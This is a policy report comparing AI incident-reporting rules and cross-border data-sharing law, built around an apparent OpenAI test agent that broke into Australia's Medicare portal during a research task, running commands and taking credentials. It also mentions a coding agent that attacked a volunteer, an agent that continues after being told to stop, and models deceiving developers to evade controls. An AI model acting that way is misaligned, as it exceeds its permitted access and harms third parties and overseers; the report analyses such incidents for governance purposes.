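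| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the report go to another country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement; no duty |
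| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical software | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it happened | The authority must inform the European Commission; outside the EU, as above |
| California's SB 53 | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority | The law names the federal government as a possible recipient, but no foreign one |
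| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incident | 72 hours | A state office | No duty |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Cyber incident above a set size, with or without AI | Usually 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator, or the sector's own authority and the police | No duty |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems beyond their original start date of August 2026, so Article 73 matters less for now than Article 55. The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, turns the vague phrase "without undue delay" in Article 55 into deadlines. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The first report can be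 incomplete, but the company must update it at least every four weeks.

China has no single AI law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that find users breaking the law with their service to restrict those users, keep records and tell the authorities. Its deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are by far the shortest, but the reports go to Chinese officials. A 2021 rule restricts warnings abroad by forbidding researchers from sharing details of an unpublished software flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

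In most of these systems, an official who wanted to warn another country would need legal permission or would have to improvise. The EU permits sharing only with regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement, and a country without one has no right to a report even if the incident happened there. Under the IHR, the WHO can warn other governments in confidence without such an arrangement.

Countries without a leading AI developer have even fewer rules. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, and collected provisions on risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. As of July 2026, 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Reporting duties mostly used channels that governments had set up for other purposes, so they fell on organisations that older laws already covered, such as supervised firms, platforms and buyers of AI systems.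 The company that built the model usually had no duty to report.

Such borrowed duties work tolerably when a bank's chatbot fails, because the bank already reports to a regulator, but they work badly when an AI company's own agent breaks into another organisation's systems. Cybersecurity and privacy laws usually require the breached organisation to report the breach, and it can't do that if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

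Companies can also disclose more in one country than in another. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the EU's AI rules will spread abroad less easily than its data-protection rules did, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. They also cite the opposite view, that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and so benefit users everywhere. Both may be right, but incident reports are paperwork, which can differ by country. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, while Australia, which had no AI reporting rule, did not hear about the break-in at its Medicare portal for a month.

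### Triggers that wait for harm

Reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that count as reportable. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU and Californian definitions, as they stood in April 2026, mostly require harm to have occurred. The EU Act's definition covers death or serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. With a partial exception for fundamental rights, the harm must already have happened. In California, even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death, injury or property damage. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues found one trigger that requires no harm, a clause in California's SB 53 on models that deceive their developer to get around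 its controls.

A proposed flow chart for deciding which incidents need an international response works rather like the one in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (IHR). Officials first ask whether AI was a cause, and whether the incident belongs to an excluded field such as military use. Events on a short always-notify list, modelled on the IHR's, then go straight to escalation. For the rest, officials check whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, assess the whole group together. They classify the harm and rate it on a five-point scale, where the top two levels count as severe. They ask whether containment needs several countries, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The eighth and last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere. Each incident falls into one of three categories: escalate, alert (other countries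 should hear about it or offer help) or discard.

Gomez and colleagues applied the chart to ten incidents. They classified five as "escalate", including a Chinese state-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. They classified two as "alert". In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

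The chart ruled out three cases for different reasons. Indian police had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the case failed at the first question. This is a weakness for a warning system because investigators may not have the suspect's chat logs in the first days after an arrest. The chart allows for degrees of confidence about AI's role, which would help if officials used them generously.

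Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets failed at the chart's second question because the chart keeps any exclusions in existing laws. Better detection would not change that result, because it follows from a choice about scope.

In the third case, OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. AI had not caused the attack, so under the chart there was no AI incident to escalate. Yet OpenAI had information that somebody outside the company needed. A duty to report AI incidents doesn't cover such warnings, which would need a separate rule about threats that providers notice while monitoring for misuse.

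Two other incidents qualified only because the chart allows harms to be counted together. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people without their consent, at a peak of roughly 6,700 an hour. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single image or conversation would count as severe, and neither the EU Act nor SB 53 has a working rule for counting them together. An EU regulation on digital failures in finance, by contrast, requires firms to combine incidents with the same cause. For ongoing harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and raise an alarm when they jump.

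The paper is not quite consistent about these two cases. It reports that both passed the severity test once assessors had grouped the events, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. The assessors seem to have relied on judgement to pass them. The test of the chart is also limited because the team that designed the chart applied it, without an independent list of incidents that should have escalated. The test is useful for showing where a definition fails, but it does not measure how often the chart would miss incidents.

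Reporting duties on developers would also leave some incidents undetected. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the project, Gomez and Machado point out that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

### The Medicare portal, day by day

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. The company had asked it to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what happened next, using almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

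On Friday 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Sometime between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. (Many accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in America.) According to OpenAI's later description, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent ran commands on the server, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own.

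By Wednesday 12 August, OpenAI's security team had a written internal record of the break-in. The team had reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack in July.

At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia at an address the public uses to report security flaws. It said a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

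**Friday 11 September, 2.12 p.m.** Staff found the message in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

On Monday 14 September the agency's security team began checking the claim. The next day it confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

By Saturday 19 September, nine days after the e-mail, the news had reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

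**Tuesday 22 September.** Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time, twelve days after OpenAI had offered them.

**Thursday 24 September.** Australians learned of the break-in from Anthony Albanese, the prime minister.

The first notice was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote in the 10 September e-mail that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed them, but its public account at the end of the month included them among the things the model took. An agency that relied on the e-mail might have seen no need to change its passwords.

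The severity of the break-in is still disputed. Using archived copies of the portal, the cybersecurity news site The Record found that the portal had allowed guest access since March 2025 and that its code sent queries to an address that required no login. Some of what the agent did may therefore have been what the site allowed any visitor to do. That analysis predates OpenAI's fuller account and doesn't cover the commands or the credentials. Outsiders could not settle the matter because, by early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Both said that the agent had taken no personal records.

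### Where the time went

From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office took 92 days, and the public waited five more.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI; Services Australia, by noticing the intrusion |
| Company decision | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| Receipt | 10 to 11 September | About 1.5 | Services Australia |
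| Escalation | 11 to 19 September | 8 | Services Australia and the agencies it told |
| Publication | 19 to 24 September | 5 | The government |

Detection took the most time, and no reporting deadline would have shortened it. Under both the EU's Code and SB 53, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, much as the IHR deadline runs from when officials have assessed an outbreak. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because a worse incident led it to investigate. Outsiders may sometimes be better at detecting incidents. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, identified swarms of agents that had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June, and linked the agents to OpenAI.

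A reporting deadline could have shortened OpenAI's month of silence. The company said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for the access and for its response. Waiting for a complete investigation is also a common reason for late outbreak reports, and the answer in both fields is a short first notice followed by updates. About three weeks into the delay, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Marles said that Altman did not mention the incident.

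If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within the Code's five-day limit, it would have sent the e-mail by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day limit would have brought the e-mail forward by two weeks, and New York's 72-hour limit by almost four. But these laws probably did not require a report to anyone. Nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and although the agent got around Australian access controls, nobody has shown that it deceived OpenAI. The Code's clause on serious cybersecurity breaches is the most likely to apply, and a report under it would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels.

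Gomez and colleagues' flow chart would have worked better. An agent that breaks into a government server during a research task looks like a developer's loss of control, which is on the always-notify list. Even if officials thought that description too strong, the break-in revealed a failure that could recur in other countries, so it would pass the near-miss test and produce an alert. OpenAI used a less sensitive threshold. It told the Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September, on the grounds that the agent had obtained what looked like public data there and that its attempts to get round the controls had failed. Those failed attempts were near misses, and the agent then moved on to the Medicare portal.

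Australia was responsible for the last nine days of delay before the Prime Minister's office heard. The WHO could have called a focal point at any hour, whereas OpenAI's warning sat in an inbox that staff opened once a day. OpenAI could have telephoned, and it had other ways to reach the government, since it was about to meet the acting prime minister. Still, a foreign company with an urgent warning should not have to guess whom to call. A single contact point for AI incidents, staffed day and night, would cost very little.

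### Did data law cause any of it?

The published accounts do not attribute any of the delay to data law. OpenAI says it was finishing its investigation. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, criticises the timing and method of the disclosure. It adds that Australian procedures were well tested against malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early.

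The facts also suggest that privacy and data sovereignty rules did not hinder the warning. The evidence consisted of OpenAI's records of an internal test, so it contained no customer's words that a privacy or localization law might protect. Australia could claim sovereignty only over its own files, and the warning was going to the government that owned them. OpenAI offered the raw evidence in its first message. The company may have been cautious for a different legal reason, since it was about to admit to access that Australia might treat as a crime, but that is a guess.

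Like the delays at Hugging Face, this case is evidence about corporate discretion and unprepared governments. It cannot show that data law is harmless in general. If a customer's agent had broken into the portal, the logs would have contained that customer's instructions, and what OpenAI could send to the Australian government might have depended on where the customer was.

### What Australia plans to do

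On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents that agents cause. The fourth is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses. One example, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is protection like that of Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use information that cyberattack victims volunteer.

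The recommendations create no legal duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes reported in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans a bill for 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The obligations it is considering for AI companies include rapidly notifying the Australian government.

The eighth recommendation works against the offer of protection. It asks officials to consider a criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The threat might well make companies test their agents more carefully, but it also gives a company that has found a break-in nobody else has noticed a reason to keep quiet. Governments faced the same problem with travel bans, which discourage countries from reporting outbreaks, and largely left it unresolved when they amended the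 IHR. Australia could avoid it by making the consequences of silence worse than those of the incident itself, for example by treating a prompt report as evidence of reasonable steps.

Enforcement is the other difficulty. Schwab and colleagues write that middle powers have to govern models built by companies they can neither license nor tax. Australia has some influence over OpenAI, which has customers there and sent an executive to apologise to parliament. It would have little over a developer with no Australian business whose agent ended up on an Australian server. This seems to be why the review's second recommendation is to keep encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" with them.

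Australia's reporting duty would also require companies to notify only the Australian government. Transluce found that AI agents had made crude hacking attempts on the Library and Archives Canada website too, though Canadian officials reported no sign of a compromise. If a company traced such attempts to its own agents, Australian law would not require it to tell the Canadian government, and nothing now obliges the Australian government to pass on a report.

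## What data localization laws allow in an AI incident report

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records did not contain any customer's words. Suppose instead that a man in India buys an account with an American AI company and uses its model to break into a public hospital in Ghana. The company's German subsidiary serves customers outside America and keeps his account data in Frankfurt. Its software flags the account, and staff can see that the attack may soon reach the intensive-care unit. They want to warn the hospital, Ghana's cybersecurity authority and its police.

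A full report would give the time and type of the event, the model version, how the safeguards failed, network indicators (such as the internet addresses used in the attack), and the prompts and outputs, and it would identify the victim and the suspect. Several data laws might block the sharing of parts of it, and they differ mostly in which recipients they cover.

### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. Its transfer rules, Articles 44 to 49, apply to sending that information to any recipient outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They protect the suspect even though he lives in India, because a German company holds his data.

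The time, the model version and the technical failure are not personal data, so the company can send them at once. It can also name the hospital, since the GDPR protects people and not institutions. Prompts and outputs are harder to share because they may contain names and belong to an account. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) point out in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* that EU law treats an internet address as personal data if somebody can link it to an individual. The address of a server that the attacker rented may identify only the hosting company, in which case it would not be personal data.

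Under Article 45, personal data can be sent freely to places whose privacy protection the European Commission considers adequate. American companies that have joined a 2023 EU–US framework qualify, so the subsidiary can probably consult its head office in California. Ghana does not qualify. Article 46 allows transfers under approved contracts, but a hospital in the middle of an attack is unlikely to sign one in time, which leaves the exceptions in Article 49.

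One exception allows transfers that are "necessary for important reasons of public interest". EU law or a member state's law must recognise that interest, according to the text in ISW Legal's *Transfers to Third Countries*, so Ghana's wish to protect its hospital is not enough. The GDPR's preamble, which VeraSafe's *Recital 112 Data transfers due to important reasons of public interest* reproduces, gives contact tracing for contagious diseases as an example but does not mention cyberattacks. The best argument that the exception covers cyberattacks is that NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity directive, lets national response teams exchange information, including personal data, with teams outside the EU. But NIS 2 also requires those exchanges to comply with data protection law, so the argument is partly circular. Germany's response team could rely on it more safely than a private company could.

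Another exception allows transfers that protect people's lives, such as those of a hospital's patients, but only if the person the data describes is unable to consent. The company could not use it to name the attacker, who is able to consent but unwilling. If the model copied patients' records into the attacker's account, the files are now in Frankfurt, and European regulators count sending data back to its country of origin as a transfer. The company could use the exception to return the records of an unconscious patient.

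As a last resort, Article 49 allows a company to make a one-off transfer of data about a few people for its own "compelling" interests. The company must then inform the regulator and the person concerned, which would tip off the attacker. Article 10, which also covers data that stays in the EU, stops private companies from handling data about criminal offences unless the law authorises it. The safest course is to give the suspect's name to the German police and let them pass it on.

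Ghana's police could also order the company to hand over the data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU countries recognise such an order only if it is "based on an international agreement". The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain how companies should respond. A foreign request does not by itself justify a transfer, but the company may comply if it has another legal ground, according to Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*.

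Article 32 of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) covers the rest of the report, because it applies to non-personal data that cloud companies and similar providers hold in the EU. Hannes Snellman's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data* quotes the requirement that they prevent "international and third-country governmental access and transfer" where it would conflict with EU or national law. *International governmental access to data*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the rules do not affect transfers to private people or companies. A voluntary warning to Ghana's authority is also lawful unless it breaks some other law, for example by revealing another customer's trade secrets. The article is mainly an obstacle to foreign governments that demand data.

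### China, the United States and India

Chinese law would matter if the attacker had routed the break-in through a rented server in Shanghai and the hosting company had kept records. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign "judicial or law enforcement" bodies without official approval. The ban covers every field of the report, since the law defines data as any record of information. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information.

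Neither article prevents the hosting company from warning the hospital. The company would need approval to warn Ghana's police, and probably also to warn the cybersecurity authority, because the Chinese term for law enforcement also covers regulators. Article 36 begins with requests from foreign authorities, so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to an unsolicited warning. But the ban itself is not limited to responses to such requests, and fines can reach five million yuan.

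Separate Chinese rules on exporting personal information apply to any recipient abroad, though a 2024 regulation waives the main formalities in emergencies that threaten people's life, health or property. State secrecy rules have no such waiver. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lists criminal investigations among the subjects that officials may classify, and it restricts disclosure to anybody without clearance. Once Chinese police classified their file on the attack, the hosting company might not be able to tell even the hospital what it contained. China's 1996 secrecy rule for outbreaks worked similarly.

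The American rule on bulk sensitive data would not stop this report. It has applied since April 2025 and restricts dealings with people and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela or Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. *What is “Bulk U.S. Sensitive Personal Data”?* (2025) lists six types of data, including health records, precise location and personal identifiers. The thresholds range from data on 100 Americans for genomes to 100,000 for identifiers. The rule targets commercial arrangements such as data sales, so it does not cover a free warning about one attacker, even if the hospital is in Havana, but it might cover a paid feed of threat data to a Chinese security company. The rule exempts data sharing under the PIP Framework but has no specific exemption for warnings about cyberattacks or AI.

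India's 2023 data protection act allows personal data to leave the country unless the government restricts transfers to a particular destination. Rules issued in November 2025 also let the government set conditions for making personal data available to "any foreign State" or a body it controls. Those conditions would cover Ghana's police, its cybersecurity authority and the hospital, but only because it is public. The act also applies to foreign companies that serve people in India, so storing the data in Frankfurt would not avoid it. The act exempts the investigation of offences under Indian law, which probably include an attack launched from India. The main obligations were not due to start until May 2027.

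The table assumes that the company sends the report voluntarily. The Chinese column applies only to data held in China and leaves out state secrets rules, which can block any field from being sent to any recipient.

| | GDPR | EU Data Act, Article 32 | China, Articles 36 and 41 | US bulk data rule | India's rules, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients covered | Anyone outside the EU and its three partner states | Foreign governments | Foreign courts, police and probably regulators | People and companies tied to six countries | Foreign states and bodies they control |
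| Time and type of event | Can go | Can go | Needs approval | Can go | Can go |
| Model version | Can go | Can go | Needs approval | Can go | Can go |
| Description of the failure | Can go without names | Can go unless it reveals protected secrets | Needs approval | Can go | Can go without names |
| Network indicators | Can go unless they identify a person | Can go | Needs approval | Can go | Conditions possible if they identify a person |
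| Prompts and outputs | Need an exception, or removal of personal details | Can go unless they reveal protected secrets | Need approval | Can go | Conditions possible |
| Victim | Hospital's name can go; names of patients and staff need an exception | Can go | Needs approval | Can go | Conditions possible for people's names |
| Suspect | Needs an exception and a legal basis for handling crime data | Does not apply | Needs approval | Can go | Conditions possible |

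The company can therefore send the hospital most of what it needs within the hour. The data laws mainly protect the suspect's identity and the full text of his prompts, and the hospital doesn't need those to shut out an intruder.

### Trade secrets, classified information and police investigations

Data law lets a company share the fields it may most want to withhold. The model version and the description of the failure can reveal how the company's safeguards work, and a detailed account of how someone bypassed them also shows other people how to do it. The company can send the network indicators first and later explain the failure to a recipient that promises confidentiality.

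American law may also restrict disclosure of the prompts. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars certain providers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. It has an exception for emergencies that threaten life, but only for disclosure to American authorities. The company could therefore give the prompts to the FBI but only the account details to Ghana's police. It is unsettled whether the act covers conversations with an AI model, and even if it does, a customer may have agreed to such disclosures in the terms of service.

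If an American intelligence agency supplied the clue to the attacker's identity, the company would need the agency's permission to repeat it. An American court can also forbid a company to tell anyone about a warrant for a customer's account. Such an order does not cover what the company found out for itself, though cautious lawyers may advise silence anyway. Police may ask the company to delay its report so that the suspect does not delete evidence. That can be a good reason to withhold his name, but it is a poor reason to withhold a list of the machines he has broken into.

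### Lawful channels for the rest

Police can share information that the company cannot. Germany, Ghana and the United States belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that India has not joined. Article 26 lets authorities in one member country send information from their own investigations to another member without being asked. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point and can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request. A 2022 protocol would speed up disclosure in emergencies, but it needs five ratifications to take effect. The United Nations cybercrime convention, which governments began signing in Hanoi in October 2025, needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

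These treaties deal with crimes, and their main offences require intent. The man's attack on the hospital clearly qualifies. But when an agent breaks into a server without being asked, as in the Medicare case, the police may have no crime to investigate. The network of national response teams would then be the better channel, since its members exchange warnings about intrusions regardless of the cause.

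### Has localization slowed the sharing of threat data?

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, who teach at Georgia Tech, studied how localization affects cyber defence. They read about 200 comments that companies, officials and others had sent to European regulators in 2020 about draft guidance on data transfers. They also checked how each item in ISO 27002, an international list of security controls, would be affected if personal data could not leave a country. They concluded that a strict ban on such transfers would hinder 13 of the 14 groups of controls, all except physical security.

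For example, if only the EU prohibited the export of logs, a company could bring all its logs to Europe and analyse them there. If India also prohibited exports, the company would have two sets of logs that nobody could lawfully combine, and an attack that left faint traces in both would be easier to miss. Forensic investigations and fraud detection face similar problems. In one actual case, the Portuguese data protection authority ordered a government agency in 2021 to stop using security services from Cloudflare, an American company.

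Swire and Kennedy-Mayo describe what a complete ban would do, and they say that they do not assess which transfers current laws prohibit. The comments were not a random sample, and only about a quarter of them raised localization. Microsoft, which sells cloud services across borders, was among the funders. A companion paper, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis to particular methods of attack and defence. Several of its authors came from CrowdStrike, a security company that had argued against the draft guidance. Neither paper measures how many warnings arrived late.

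Defenders of localization mostly worry about foreign surveillance. The EU's top court struck down an earlier data agreement with the United States in 2020 because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo reply that most threat data have little to do with foreign intelligence, so a general ban on transfers is too broad. They are right about a list of malicious addresses, but AI logs may contain months of a customer's private questions, which an intelligence agency would like to read.

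Some governments also hope localization will help a domestic security industry grow. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo doubt that small countries could match the best foreign services, and expect attackers to target those countries in the meantime. They accept that China, with its large internal market, has less to lose. They suggest that countries that keep their localization rules add an exception to let foreign experts see data when local staff cannot solve a problem, provided the transfer is necessary and proportionate.

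### What happened when domain owners' names disappeared

WHOIS offers better evidence of how a data law affects threat sharing. It is a public directory of who registered each internet domain name, and investigators who had found one of a criminal's websites used it to find the others. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, let the companies that sell and manage them hide owners' details. This hid the data from German investigators as much as from foreign ones, so the case shows the effect of a privacy rule more than of a restriction on sending data abroad.

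In *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, Lu, Liu and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion records on 267 million domain names, collected in 2018 and 2019. More than 85% of the large providers hid the details of European owners. More than 60% also hid other owners' details, which the GDPR did not require. ICANN's instructions were vague and came only a week before the law took effect, so many companies took what seemed the safest course and hid everyone's details. Of 51 earlier security papers that had used WHOIS, 69% had needed information that was now hidden.

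Investigators said that ICANN's restrictions on WHOIS data hurt their work. Two industry groups, APWG and M3AAWG, surveyed more than 300 of them for the *ICANN GDPR WHOIS Users Survey* (2018) and found delays to investigations. A follow-up, *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021), found that two-thirds of 277 respondents reported being less able to detect malicious domains. About 94% said the changes made it harder to link domains to the people behind them, and over 70% said that responses now took unacceptably long. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the survey reached an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 investigators and those with complaints had more reason to answer. Marby (2021), then ICANN's chief executive, replied that ICANN had preserved the system as far as the law allowed by restricting most personal data to tiered access.

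Tiered access means asking the company for the hidden details, and it has worked badly. ICANN's central service for such requests received more than 3,700 in a two-year pilot that ended in November 2025. Companies approved 26% and denied 55%, according to ICANN (2026). The rest were partly approved or concerned data that were already public. Barnett (2024) reported that approvals took 5.3 days on average early in the pilot, but about 65% of the security experts in the 2021 survey wanted an answer within a day. "Cannot disclose due to applicable law" made up 30% of the reasons for denial. Another 46% were procedural, meaning the request was incomplete or the applicant was told to try something else first.

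The predicted surge in spam did not happen. *90 Days of GDPR* (Liska and Liska, 2018) found that spam made up 85.28% of e-mail on 1 May 2018 and 85.14% on 1 August, as SC World reported. Farzaneh Badii, who took part in ICANN's policy debates, concluded that WHOIS, the directory of domain owners, was a useful but probably replaceable tool against spam. CircleID's *Not So Fast* (2018) objected that spam volume was the wrong measure, because spammers depend on having many internet addresses and gain little from more domains. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, said the real damage was to the pursuit of career criminals. The critics have the better argument, because WHOIS helps to connect crimes after they happen, and losing it need not change the number of crimes.

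Rules that hide domain owners' contact details can make fraudsters harder to trace, but they also protect owners' privacy and reduce spam. For *Decoding GDPR's Impact on WHOIS Data and Spam Emails*, Sattler (2025) registered 66 domains, some with public contact details and some with hidden ones, and monitored their mailboxes for a year. Those with public details received an average of 12.76 spam e-mails each, and the others 0.12.

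The most worrying part of this record for AI incident reports is that so many companies hid more than they had to. A company with a few hours to decide whether an internet address counts as personal data faces the same uncertainty as the domain sellers. A European regulator can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for wrongly sending the address, but it will often face no penalty for leaving the address out. Regulators could weaken this incentive to withhold data by publishing a short list of fields that companies may always send in an emergency. The suspect would lose little privacy, since the list would not need to include his name.

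## Monitoring AI misuse when customers and countries keep the logs

In the hypothetical attack on the Ghanaian hospital, the AI company had something to report because its software had flagged the attacker's account. Flagging an account often requires records of what the customer typed. In 2026, AI developers and their business customers argued over who should hold such records, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems that leave them under the customer's control. Misuse monitoring can continue with these systems, but the developer learns less about what the software finds, so it has less to tell a victim abroad.

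### Why providers want stored logs

Under zero data retention, a provider can check each request as it arrives, but it deletes the customer's prompts and outputs once it has processed the request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this arrangement because their files are confidential.

Checking requests one at a time catches plainly dangerous ones but works less well on harmful plans spread over several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a planned cyberattack. Anthropic was also concerned about larger campaigns, such as spying by states and extortion with stolen data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations from the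 company's September threat report. In that operation, one AI agent delegated parts of the attacks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Stored logs also help to expose thieves using honest customers' accounts and agents that misbehave on their own. A thief's activity may look odd only when compared with the account's past use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Software that checks only the latest action would miss the problem.

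These are good reasons to keep some record, though not necessarily the full text. Under older zero-retention contracts, Anthropic ordinarily stored no conversations but kept the results of its automated safety checks. Full text matters most when a flag is ambiguous and a person has to tell an attack from a legitimate security test. When they announced their new systems, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how much misuse they had found only through stored logs, so although the case that logs help is convincing, the size of the benefit is unknown.

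### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. The company required every prompt and output from either model to be stored for 30 days, whether customers used it directly or through a cloud company. Consumer accounts already worked this way, so the change affected businesses with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic had studied the issue before the release, finishing an internal report on data retention and safeguards by April, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

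Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, automated systems scan the stored conversations, and by default no employee can read them. When the software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It may hold flagged ones for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

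Customers objected quickly. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the market research firm Forrester, warned them that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and had no opt-out. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use inside the company. The GDPR does not ban storing data for a month for security reasons, so Willing's explanation, which partly blames the GDPR, is too simple. But a law firm would have to justify letting another company keep its clients' papers, and its duty of confidentiality might forbid that.

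Most of these objections would have arisen even if no data had crossed a border. The customers that Anthropic later named as advisers were mainly American and included the largest US banks. The dispute is therefore better evidence about commercial confidentiality than about data sovereignty. Still, many governments would also ask for the logs to be kept in an account that the customer controls.

### Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

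OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. A customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, software looks for patterns across related requests. When it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the category of risk and its severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to send it as part of an appeal. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report them.

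In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He considered OpenAI's design workable and expected verification to be the hard part. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers and planned to begin a broader rollout in September, along with a technical white paper.

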